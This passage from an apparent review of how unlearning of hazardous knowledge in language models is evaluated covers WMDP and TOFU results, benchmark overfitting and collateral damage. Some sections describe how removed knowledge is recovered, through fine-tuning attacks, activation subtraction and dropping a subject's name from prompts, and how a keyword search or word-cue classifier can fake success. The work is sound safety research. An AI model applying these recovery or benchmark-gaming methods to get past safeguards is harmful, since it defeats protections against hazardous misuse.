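Researchers want to judge a generated corpus before spending time on unlearning. They have mainly measured its relevance to the domain, its diversity and its coverage.

Zhu and colleagues measured relevance by showing two large language models pairs of passages and asking which passage was closer to the domain. Both models preferred the textbook biosecurity text to WMDP's expert corpus, although the expert corpus usually produced more forgetting. A passage on community health programmes may well be more relevant to the word "biosecurity" than a technical virology paper.

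Xu and colleagues avoided these judgements by using embeddings. They sampled 1,000 passages from each corpus, kept those nearest to the domain's keyword, and measured the distance between their centre and the keyword's on a two-dimensional map. Because only the nearest passages count, a corpus could score well even if most of it were off topic. They measured diversity with remote-clique, a score that rises as passages differ more in meaning and style. The table shows their biosecurity measurements beside Llama 3's biology score after RMU, with size in chunks of 128 tokens.

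| Corpus | Distance from keyword (lower is more relevant) | Diversity | Chunks | Biology score after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiForget | 19.9 | 0.363 | 9,196 | 26.5% |
| Expert | 44.4 | 0.137 | 24,453 | 28.4% |
| Textbook | 29.7 | 0.153 | 20,505 | 33.0% |
| Filtered | 37.0 | 0.337 | 26,105 | 55.8% |
| Key facts | 44.1 | 0.181 | 20,000 | 70.4% |

The measures do not consistently match how much forgetting a corpus produces. BiForget's corpus ranks first on all of them and produced the most forgetting, but the expert corpus produced the second most despite being the least relevant and least diverse of the five. The filtered corpus is almost as diverse as BiForget's, probably because it covers all of biology, but it did badly.

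The textbook study tested diversity more directly by removing steps from the pipeline. It measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more word sequences and are therefore less diverse. For biosecurity, removing all the intermediate steps raised Self-BLEU from 0.76 to 0.93 and lowered average $U$ from 17.8 to 14.2. For cybersecurity, removing steps made almost no difference. The biosecurity results also differed by unlearning method. Without the steps, Llama 3's $U$ fell from 21.4 to 5.0 with RR but rose from 15.5 to 20.3 with RMU, and Mistral's results changed in the same directions. If RMU works largely by reacting to a field's vocabulary, varied text would add little, so a developer can't judge a corpus without knowing which method it will be used with.

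The evidence for coverage is somewhat better. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used less of the memory graph, forgetting weakened while knowledge of neighbours stayed about the same. But they measured coverage against items the model had already mentioned, so a fact it never mentioned could not count as missing. BiForget's stopping rule has a similar limit, because new passages may stop adding variety when the model starts repeating itself, long before it has covered the field. Finding what a generator left out requires a list of the field's contents from another source, and for hazardous topics the people who could write that list are the experts the method was supposed to replace.

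## When the forget corpus and the test questions do not match

Test questions written by experts can serve as a partial list of this kind. Comparing them with the forget corpus can reveal three kinds of mismatch. Suppose a researcher tries to remove knowledge of gout by training on papers about it. Some questions may cover something the papers lack, such as how to read an X-ray of a swollen toe. The papers may also contain facts that no question covers, such as how the kidneys handle uric acid. Finally, the papers are continuous prose while the questions offer four short options, so the same fact appears in different forms.

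If the forget corpus lacks the fact that a question tests, a wrong answer can't come from training on that fact. If no question tests part of the corpus, the model can keep or lose the knowledge in that part without changing its score. If the corpus and the questions differ in form, a method may work on articles but fail on questions, or the reverse.

### Biology: a close fit

WMDP's forget corpus and questions match most closely in biology, because Li and colleagues built the corpus from the papers behind the questions. This makes the test partly circular, since the experts' choice of papers determined both what the model is trained to forget and what it is tested on. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model has forgotten hazardous facts from other papers.

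Overlap between the forget corpus and the test questions matters less than one might expect. A forget corpus of 30 articles lowers the score about as much as one of 600, even though 30 articles are too few to answer most of the questions.

The corpus also contains far more material than the questions cover. Xu and colleagues count 24,453 chunks of 128 tokens in it, or about 19 for every question. If a typical question depends on a sentence or two, almost all of the corpus is untested, including harmless passages like the one on urinary infections.

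### Cybersecurity: questions about reading code

Almost half of the first edition's cybersecurity questions (1,090 of 2,225) test whether a model can read technical material. Of these, 410 concern assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor runs), 380 concern functions in a program, and 300 concern packets, the units in which data travels over a network. The forget corpus consists of prose and code that Li and colleagues found on GitHub by searching for attack techniques. It may include some assembly code or packets, but they didn't select it to match these questions.

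Someone who reads code well can often work out what a function does without having read anything about hacking. A model retrained without the GitHub passages would probably keep much of this skill, so the right score for an unlearned model may be well above 25%. CUT, however, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 42.9% to 24.9%.

Whether the model lost its ability to read code depends on how well it could read code before. Suppose it originally scored 42.9% on both the reading questions and the rest. To average 24.9% while keeping its reading score, it would have had to score below 8% on the rest, which is far worse than guessing. Under this assumption, its reading score must have fallen too.

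But the model may have been guessing on the reading questions all along. Even GPT-4 scored only 51.8% on cybersecurity, against 81.6% on biology. If the model was guessing, it would have started at about 60% on the rest, and losing the knowledge those questions test would explain the whole drop. Separate scores for each category would show whether this is right, preferably from one of the newer models that score around 70%. Researchers could also ask about harmless code, such as a function that sorts a list. A model that reads this code well but fails on WMDP's code is probably reacting to the subject.

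### Chemistry as a control

The chemistry questions, which have no forget corpus, can also be used to compare CUT with three older methods. The table gives Zephyr-7B's scores after it unlearned biology and cybersecurity with each method. LLMU builds on gradient ascent. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on forget text away from the original model's, and SSD weakens parameters that matter more for forget text than for retain text.

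| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 58.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 40.5% | 57.0% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 43.4% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% | 41.5% |

All three older methods lowered MMLU scores more than chemistry scores, so their chemistry losses look like general damage. CUT lowered chemistry by 3.7 points and MMLU by only 1.5. But 3.7 points is about 15 questions out of 412, so some of the difference could be noise. Yi-34B lost 4.2 points on chemistry after CUT, but it also lost 3.9 on MMLU.

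RMU left the chemistry score unchanged in the original results. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which RMU lowered it only from 48.3% to 47.1%. The drop in the chemistry score after CUT was probably a side effect, perhaps caused by vocabulary that chemistry shares with biology.

The chemistry questions have the same four-option format as the others, and the model still answers them about as well as before. So CUT and RMU can't have lowered the other two scores just by breaking the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

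### What a fall to chance can mean

Li and colleagues score WMDP by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D and counting the most likely letter as its answer, so the model can't abstain. A score near 25% could therefore come from a model that has lost the knowledge, one that malfunctions on text from the field, or one that has learned to refuse.

A model can score near chance with all its knowledge intact. Liu and colleagues' method, ECO, does not change the model's parameters. A small classifier checks each prompt, and if the prompt seems to concern a forbidden subject, ECO adds noise to the prompt's token embeddings. With ECO, Zephyr-7B scored 24.7% on biology, 26.5% on chemistry and 24.4% on cybersecurity, all closer to chance than with RMU, and its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. This may be enough for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, but anyone with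 the parameters could run the model without the classifier.

*Leak@k* (2025) adds a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, so that the model can abstain. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The increase could reflect ignorance, but a model that malfunctions on technical terms might also choose the apology, because it contains none and the test selects the option to whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Researchers could check for this by replacing the apology with an ordinary but irrelevant sentence. The NPO model also often wrote gibberish when it answered in its own words, which suggests that ignorance is not the only cause.

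NPO's effects extend well beyond biology. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to tell an NPO model's responses from the original model's. Classifiers trained only on responses to forget-related prompts were still at least 98% accurate on responses to MMLU questions, for all four models tested. Losing some knowledge of virology wouldn't make a model's answers about history so easy to recognise. RMU's effects were harder to detect, and a classifier needed training examples from both kinds of prompt to recognise them reliably.

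Another clue is that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the CUT model's score. Li and colleagues describe this text as the benign corpus, which covers subjects such as databases and operating systems, but they call it the forget corpus in the caption of their graph. If the description is right, the extra training is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so the model probably still had the knowledge.

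### Fitting a method to the questions

Thaker and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions. If the questions are the only clear statement of what a model should forget, a method can succeed by handling only those questions. This risk is greater when the target is vaguer, as in RWKU, which supplies only a name.

To show how easy this is, they "solved" TOFU with a text search. Their program searched the question and the model's answer for the full name of any author to be forgotten. If it found one, it replaced the answer with an apology, leaving the model's knowledge intact. With two or ten authors to forget, the program blocked every question about them. With twenty, it missed one question, where the text gave only a surname. It left every answer about the other authors unchanged.

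Thaker and colleagues' second example is the first version of ECO, whose classifier was trained on WMDP and MMLU questions instead of the forget corpus. The testing software opens every prompt with a sentence that names the subject. Many of the MMLU subjects had "college" in their names and the WMDP subjects didn't, so the classifier could separate them perfectly by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

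They then trained their own classifier on WMDP's corpora. It did no better than chance at telling WMDP questions from MMLU questions, probably because scraped articles differ so much in form from multiple-choice questions.

A classifier trained on half of the questions did much better. When it was used to filter the other half, it lowered the biology score to 31.7%, about the same as RMU, and left the virology score at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. It was much weaker on cybersecurity, where the score was 39.8%. Researchers who want a good result therefore have a strong incentive to train on the questions, even though real users' requests may look nothing like them.

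A method can also be fitted to the test questions without training on them. Li and colleagues tried many settings for CUT, including different layers and between 10 and 1,000 training batches, and compared the runs by their WMDP and MMLU scores. The settings in the textbook study were chosen similarly. Choosing among many runs by test score favours settings that happen to suit the test. A simple remedy is to choose the settings using half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

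In the later version of ECO, Liu and colleagues answer the main objection by keeping the real WMDP questions out of the process until the final test. They train the classifier on synthetic data and set the amount of noise using 100 questions and answers written by GPT-4. The low scores show that the classifier recognises questions it hasn't seen. But the researchers can still set the noise to produce random guessing, so a score near 25% mostly shows that the classifier works.

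Question formats have changed less. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists how earlier papers evaluated twelve unlearning methods. Those papers used WMDP's forget test for seven of the methods, always in multiple-choice form. Fan and colleagues added questions that the model answers in its own words, and concluded that multiple-choice scores often overstate the success of unlearning.

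### Auditing coverage

A coverage audit compares two sets of material fact by fact. *Confess What You Know* (2026) audits forget sets that a method built without seeing TOFU's original data, comparing them with the original 400 question-answer pairs covering 20 authors. Recall is the share of the original facts that the new set contains, and precision is the share of the new set that matches the original. In one case, removing pairs that the model couldn't reliably answer cut the new set from 757 pairs to 300 and improved the overall match, mainly by raising precision.

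The same measures would suit WMDP, with the test questions as the list. Low recall would mean that the corpus lacks material the questions test, and low precision would mean that much of the corpus is not tested by any question. For cybersecurity, an auditor would have to treat the reading questions separately, because they test a skill, which can't be looked up in a corpus the way a fact can.

Audits contain errors too. When the judge in *Confess What You Know* compared the correct list with itself, the combined score was 0.983 instead of 1. The audit also counts a fact as missing if the new set splits it across two pairs.

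*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler measure, Knowledge Coverage. It uses an automatic similarity score to match each pair in the forget set with the most similar pair in the target set. It then adds up the best score for each target pair and divides by the number of target pairs, so a target pair without a match contributes nothing. But two sentences that differ only in a birth year can receive almost the same score as identical ones. The stricter audit avoids this by requiring the value itself to match.

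*Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks for material in the forget corpus that no question tests. It converts the corpus into a graph in which each link is one fact, such as "colchicine treats gout". It then removes links that also appear in the retain corpus and aims to test every link that remains. This would close many gaps in an ordinary benchmark. But with WMDP's biology papers, it would also test harmless facts missing from the retain corpus and would count a model as failing if it still knew them. The list of hazardous facts might also be too dangerous to publish.

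### New questions and other formats

Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold back some questions, including some in formats that developers haven't seen. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows why this matters. Unlearned models made many mistakes on the forget questions used in training, but far fewer on new questions that expressed the same claims differently. (Forgetting facts that never appeared in training is a separate matter.)

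The question format also affected the measured damage. When tested on knowledge they should have kept, the models did worst on fill-in-the-blank questions and best on multiple choice. MMLU, which is entirely multiple-choice, may therefore understate collateral damage.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses the term "form-dependent bias" for forgetting that fails to carry over from one form of text to another. An example is the model trained on running text to forget Harry Potter. Thaker and colleagues cite work in which it still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

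*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes some simple checks for WMDP. The researchers leave the subject's name out of the prompt, because including it makes models more likely to refuse. They also put five answered MMLU questions from an unrelated subject before the test question, or replace technical terms with everyday words. The five examples can't teach a model virology, so if they raise its score, the model must already have had some of the knowledge.

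Researchers can also remove the answer options. Rathi and Radford tested their removal of medical knowledge by how well the models predicted medical papers, by multiple-choice examinations, and by written answers to common health questions. *DETER* hides the options, as Verified Cloze does, but measures only the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the 25% floor, but a model that has broken down will also assign the correct answer a low probability.

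Written answers make a breakdown easier to see. Whoever grades them should count gibberish separately from coherent wrong answers.

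## Whether forgetting extends beyond the facts in the corpus

New question formats can show whether a model has forgotten a fact from the forget corpus. Developers also want the model to forget dangerous facts missing from the corpus, because no team could list them all. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing what to unlearn with choosing a reward for an AI agent, where designers often discover what they left out only after the agent exploits the omission. Forgetting therefore has to spread from the listed facts to unlisted dangerous ones without reaching benign knowledge.

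Forgetting can extend beyond the facts in the corpus in several ways, which need different tests. Suppose researchers train a model to forget that urate crystals in the joints cause gout.

| Forgetting spreads to | A question that tests this |
|---|---|
| Other wordings of the fact | Which disease begins when needles of urate collect in a joint? |
| Other languages | The same question in Turkish |
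| Unlisted facts on the topic | Why does gout often start in the big toe? |
| Conclusions from several facts | Would a drug that lowers uric acid prevent gout? |

### Other wordings

To test new wordings, researchers keep the fact constant and write the training and test questions separately. For SUITE, the data set used in the Challenger experiment, Peleg and colleagues created 15 variants of every forget question. One language model produced the training variants and another produced the test variants, so an unlearned model couldn't pass by recognising a writing style. It is sensible to count a fact as known if any variant reveals it, because an attacker needs only one question that works.

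Forgetting a fact in one direction often left it available in the other. After NPO training on direct questions alone, direct questions elicited 16% of the facts, down from 92%, but reverse questions, which ask for the event, still elicited 92%. When the training data also included reverse questions, the share they elicited fell to zero.

How a model first learned a fact also affects unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on one description of each fact with models fine-tuned on several paraphrases. The paraphrased facts were consistently easier to unlearn. This is mildly encouraging for scientific knowledge, which appears in training data in many wordings, though the facts in this experiment came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

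### Other languages

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that removal should still hold in new situations, such as in foreign languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested this by translating TOFU's facts about invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about the authors in one language, made it forget two of them in the same or another language, and questioned it in all five. The unlearning method trained the model to prefer an "I don't know" answer. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

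The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions in the language in which it learned the facts. The last five columns give the change in its score on the forgotten authors, averaged over five choices of authors to forget.

| Language of learning | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
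| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well in the language in which the model had learned the facts, and much less well in other languages. Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in Turkish and none of what it had learned in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a family. For unlearning in English, script seems to matter more than family, since Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English, while Russian is distantly related but uses another alphabet. The evidence from unlearning in other languages is less clear, because the ranges for the effects of unlearning in Turkish (−16 ± 13) and Chinese (−7 ± 9) on facts learned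 in English overlap.

Results are harder to interpret when the questions are in a different language from the one in which the model learned the facts. The model that learned about the authors in English scored only 11 on German questions before any unlearning, so unlearning could barely lower its score. When the researchers told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. It could process the questions and retrieve the facts, but couldn't express them well in German. A multilingual test therefore has to control the language of both the question and the answer.

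Xiang and colleagues also reversed much of the forgetting without retraining. They had a copy of the model unlearn different authors, measured how this changed its activations, and subtracted that change from the activations of the original unlearned model. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. The correction contained no facts about the forgotten authors, so those facts must still have been in the parameters. The researchers used the forget questions to choose the correction's strength, so an attacker without those questions might recover less.

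Peleg and colleagues found a much smaller language problem. After unlearning with SUITE, a set of hostile prompts, including questions in French and Spanish, raised the share of facts counted as known by at most two percentage points. However, French and Spanish use the same script as English, and the increase includes only facts that the ordinary questions hadn't already drawn out. Neither study covers the case that matters most for hazards, a technical fact that a model learned during pretraining from papers in several unrelated languages.

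### Unlisted facts on the same topic

To test whether forgetting spreads beyond the facts used in training, researchers split the facts a model should forget into two parts, train it to forget one part, and test it on both. Li and colleagues ran an early, small version of this test with 122 withheld questions.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of personal details listed for forgetting from 5% to 100%. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on Enron emails that a regulator had made public. The model then had to forget personal details such as email addresses. The researchers asked it for the details directly, then again after fine-tuning the unlearned model on 50 examples. The table shows the share of details recovered when 20% were listed, with results for listed details before those for unlisted ones. The last column scores answers about the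 news articles, which the model was supposed to retain.

| Model | Direct questions | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% / 0.4% | 54.3% / 54.7% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% / 0.5% | 56.8% / 58.2% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0% / 0% | 18.3% / 20.3% | 8.4 |

On direct questions, the model forgot the unlisted details as thoroughly as the listed ones. Listing only 5% of the details brought the rates for both groups below 1%. But most of the details returned after fine-tuning, whether or not they had been listed. Listing half of them lowered the rate after gradient ascent to 30.8% for listed details and 32.5% for unlisted ones, so a larger forget set made forgetting more durable for both.

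Before unlearning, the model gave only 14.5% of the details when asked directly, although it evidently knew far more, so the drop to 0.5% is less impressive than it looks. The retrained reference model recovered 13.1% after fine-tuning even though it had never seen the emails, probably because company addresses follow a pattern. The RMU model was not far above that baseline, but it also lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

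All the questions also followed one template, which asked for a type of detail about a named person. Training on a few of them may simply have taught the model not to answer questions of that form. The retain questions were about news, so they couldn't show whether the model would still give an address it was supposed to keep.

The finding that listed and unlisted facts behave alike did not hold on TOFU. Chen and colleagues tested 424 questions about the invented authors' birth dates and birthplaces, again listing 20%. Gradient ascent reduced direct recovery to zero for both groups, but after fine-tuning, 26.2% of the listed facts came back, compared with 8.8% of the unlisted ones.

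### What determines how far forgetting spreads

In the Enron data, forgetting did not spread between people who knew each other. A person's position in the network of senders and recipients had almost no correlation with how much the model forgot about them (−0.05). Forgetting of an unlisted detail correlated much more strongly with the similarity of its training gradient to those of the listed details, at 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

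A short calculation explains most of this. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the prediction loss on the listed facts. A small gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta\bar g$, and the loss on any other fact $x$ changes by approximately

$$L(x;\theta+\eta\bar g) - L(x;\theta) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta)\cdot \bar g$$

The right-hand side is the step size multiplied by the similarity score that Chen and colleagues used, and the left-hand side is almost the same as their measure of forgetting. Gradient ascent should therefore produce a strong correlation, at least while the steps are small. The result is still useful because it suggests that how forgetting spreads depends on how the model processes two facts, which may not match how an expert would group them.

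The researchers used this similarity to choose a better forget set. The most representative 10% of the details limited recovery after fine-tuning to 32.2%, close to what gradient ascent achieved with a random half. But their procedure averages the gradient over the entire forget set, which a developer can't do without the unlisted facts.

Another approach deals with unlisted text during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) sends updates from labelled forget text to one region of the network, which the researchers later delete. In a 28-million-parameter model, this worked even when they labelled only some of the forget text, though performance on retained text fell as they routed more data. Shilov and colleagues later found a likely reason that partial labelling was enough: once the region had specialised, unlabelled forget text updated it more strongly than unlabelled retain text did. The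 method can therefore remove what the model learned from some documents that a filter misses, but the developer must choose the topic before pretraining.

### Held-out facts as a test of removal

In PrivUn, some facts are missing from the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divide facts for a different purpose:

1. They choose facts that are independent, so that nobody could guess one from the others.
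2. They unlearn all of them.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts.
4. They test it on the rest.

If fine-tuning on some of the facts restores accuracy on the rest, it can't have taught the model those other facts, so unlearning must have hidden them. This test relies on a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the resulting parameters should be the same, apart from chance, as if the model had originally learned 1949. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original parameters and $U$ the unlearning method, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ must be zero.

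Independent facts are hard to find in real subjects. Deeb and Roger used the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of unrelated MMLU subjects, and randomly generated birthdays. They also had to filter WMDP, because some of its questions test skills and others rely on the same piece of information. They found that the unlearning methods of the time hid most pretraining knowledge rather than removing it.

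Later work adopted the test. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports recovery as accuracy after the fine-tuning attack minus accuracy before it. That difference can mislead when methods start from different scores. A model that goes from 25% to 45% shows a larger recovery than one that goes from 40% to 50%, but the second model is more accurate after the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions of the model with almost equal accuracy before the attack. On both data sets in this comparison, the attack recovered less knowledge when the paper's method, MCU, was added.

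### Conclusions from several facts

A model can also reveal a forgotten fact through other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that forgets that Camila Flores is Wyatt Ross's mother but still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Anyone can infer the forgotten fact from the other two. The paper calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model retains, given a set of logical rules.

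The model doesn't have to forget everything related to the fact. It has to forget the fact itself and at least one link in every chain that leads to it. In this small example, forgetting either the marriage or Wyatt's father would be enough. A set of facts that breaks every chain, with nothing unnecessary in it, is a minimal deep unlearning set. Let $U$ be the facts that a method removed, $\mathcal{M}$ the collection of all minimal sets and $\mathcal{K}$ everything the model knew. The scores are

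$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*|}$$

where accuracy uses the minimal set that gave the best recall. A method that removed only the statement about Wyatt would have a recall of one half and perfect accuracy.

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The methods could remove a single target fact cleanly, but they could not also remove the facts that implied it without losing more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Larger models did better, perhaps because they represent the connections between facts more coherently.

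Other tests require the model to make the inference itself. *Breaking Chains* (2024) uses questions that depend on two facts, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares six kinds of chained question and finds that the kind most often tested can greatly overstate success. For one method on Llama-3.1-8B, the forgetting score was 63.5 on that kind but 27.6 on another. In several cases, the model answered chained questions better after unlearning than before. These tests are less strict than deep unlearning, because a model may fail to combine two facts that a person could ask for separately and easily combine.

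### Rebuilding a capability from benign parts

Barez and colleagues extend this concern from facts to capabilities. They argue that a capability such as writing an exploit draws on many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless. A model that has forgotten a particular exploit could reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts, and one that has forgotten a route for making a chemical might find another. If so, removing every hazardous text could leave the capability intact, and removing the harmless knowledge as well would damage the model for legitimate users.

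The evidence that a model can reconstruct removed facts from its remaining knowledge consists of examples rather than an experiment. Multi-step tests don't settle the question, because an unlearned model that answers an indirect question may be retrieving a fact it still stores. A better test would use a reference model retrained without the forget set. If that model could solve the task from general knowledge, it would be reconstructing the answer rather than retrieving it.

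The family example suggests that a developer could break every chain by removing just one link from each, choosing the links that matter least to legitimate users. This works when someone can list the chains, as Wu and colleagues could with 48 rules. Nobody has such a list for virology, and in some chains every link may be important to medicine.

A better reply is that reasoning can't supply every missing fact. A model can't deduce whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949, and much laboratory knowledge is similarly arbitrary, such as the temperature at which a procedure works, which someone has to measure. Barez and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for software, where a model can reason from the code and test its ideas easily, than for biology, where it would need experiments. Removing facts might still slow an attacker down in biology, though less so as models get better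 at planning and interpreting experiments.

Barez and colleagues also point out that a model may not recognise a security flaw in the code it writes if it has forgotten how such flaws work.

### The same spread can be success or damage

Broad forgetting conflicts with low collateral damage because gradient ascent does not depend on whether a fact is hazardous. If a dangerous fact and a benign fact outside the forget corpus have gradients equally similar to those of the facts in it, the model will lose both to the same extent unless training on the retain corpus preserves the benign one.

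Peleg and colleagues found a conflict between forgetting and retention. Their original model answered 51.1% of the retain questions correctly. After training on the simpler data, a combination of gradient ascent and ordinary training on retain text left only 16% of the Challenger facts recoverable by any question, but retain accuracy fell to 23.8%. RMU kept retain accuracy at 46.9% but left every fact recoverable. When the training data marked the boundary in more detail, the gradient ascent method left only 4% of the facts recoverable and kept retain accuracy at 45.2%. Better data can therefore reduce the conflict, but it doesn't remove it.

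Researchers also disagree about what should happen to an unlisted fact. In SUITE, the model should forget 25 listed facts and keep everything else, including the date of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. In PrivUn, it should forget unlisted personal details along with the listed ones. Forgetting that spread from the listed facts to their neighbours would therefore be a success in PrivUn but damage in SUITE. *GONE* (2026) combines the two demands by testing chains that lead to a removed fact while requiring the model to keep unrelated facts a few links away. But its links come from a general knowledge graph, which records how facts are related but not which are dangerous. *Breaking Chains* acknowledges that it is debatable how many links a model should forget.

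No data set yet defines how far forgetting should extend in a hazardous field. Besides the facts to forget and the facts to keep, it would need a third group of dangerous facts that experts have identified but left out of the forget corpus. If the topic were gout, researchers might train a model to forget the role of urate crystals, hold out the effect of cold on crystal formation, and keep the role of the kidneys. They could then measure separately how much knowledge the model lost of the held-out facts and of the retained facts. The two groups would need similar vocabulary and question formats, because otherwise a method that responded only to wording could appear to distinguish dangerous facts from safe ones.

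## Measuring damage near the removed knowledge

To detect damage close to the removed knowledge, researchers need to test related knowledge specifically. Most papers report collateral damage as a change in the average MMLU score, which gives high-school geography the same weight as virology.

### How an average hides damage

CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's average on MMLU by only 1.5 points. Li and colleagues also reported separate scores for four subjects close to the hazardous knowledge and repeated the test on the larger Yi-34B.

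| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Zephyr-7B lost 29.5 points on virology and ended below chance. If all 57 subjects have equal weight, that loss lowers the average by

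$$\frac{29.5}{57} \approx 0.5 \text{ points.}$$

If the average weights every subject equally, scores in almost three subjects would have to drop as much as virology's to lower it by 1.5 points. If it weights every question equally, the loss is even harder to see, because virology has fewer questions than most subjects.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the subjects without separate scores. If all subjects are weighted equally, the four neighbouring subjects account for about 0.8 of the 1.5 points that Zephyr-7B lost, so the other 53 lost less than a point each on average. In Yi-34B, the other subjects lost about 2.5 points each, so the damage was more widespread than in Zephyr-7B. It was also more severe in computer security.

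An average can also reverse a ranking of methods. Of the four methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, CUT left the highest MMLU score and the lowest virology score. After LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, the model still answered 40% to 41% of the virology questions correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to CUT because it removed far more of the hazardous knowledge. The older methods might have damaged virology just as much if the researchers had pushed them to the same WMDP score.

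Scores for single subjects are noisier than the average. MMLU has 100 questions on computer security and 100 on college computer science, so sampling error alone could move a score by about ten points up or down. Zephyr-7B's three-point loss in computer science amounts to three questions and is weak evidence of damage, but the virology losses are far too large to be sampling error.

### What the choice of neighbour decides

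In the extra tests on economics, law and physics, Li and colleagues paired each subject to be removed with a neighbouring subject that the model should keep. Liu and colleagues later repeated the tests with RMU. Both methods lowered Zephyr-7B's scores on the removed subjects to between 22% and 29%. The table shows the results for the neighbouring subjects.

| Removed subject | Neighbour to keep | Before and after CUT | Before and after RMU |
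|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% | 47.4% → 41.2% |
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% | 74.1% → 37.0% |
| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% | 34.6% → 29.2% |

Removing law with either method destroyed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence. In mathematics, the model started only 9.6 points above chance. Removing physics with CUT erased about a tenth of that margin, and removing it with RMU erased more than half. Even RMU's loss is only 20 questions out of 370, so testing a model that was good at mathematics would give a much clearer result.

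The neighbours also differ in how they relate to the removed subjects. Jurisprudence is the theory of law, so its questions use much the same vocabulary as law questions. Physicists use mathematics, but most mathematics questions involve no physics. If Li and colleagues had chosen astronomy as the neighbour of physics, physics might have looked as hard to separate from its neighbour as law did.

Removing law also damaged other subjects, even though the three subjects were chosen partly because they were considered relatively separate from the rest of MMLU. The full MMLU score fell from 58.6% to 50.8%. If every subject counts equally, the law subjects and jurisprudence explain only about 1.9 of those 7.8 points, so the other 54 subjects must have lost about six points on average. History and politics were plausibly affected, but the paper gives no separate scores for them.

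Researchers who remove hazardous knowledge have the same freedom to choose which neighbouring subjects they report. CUT would look precise if a paper reported only college biology, but destructive if it reported only virology. Researchers can limit this freedom by naming several of these subjects before they run the experiment. They also need to say which losses they would regret.

ECO, Liu and colleagues' method of corrupting prompts, left scores on all three neighbouring subjects unchanged because its classifier didn't flag their questions. A neighbour's score under ECO therefore reflects which questions the classifier flags and doesn't measure how closely the model connects law with jurisprudence.

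### From a few neighbours to a curve

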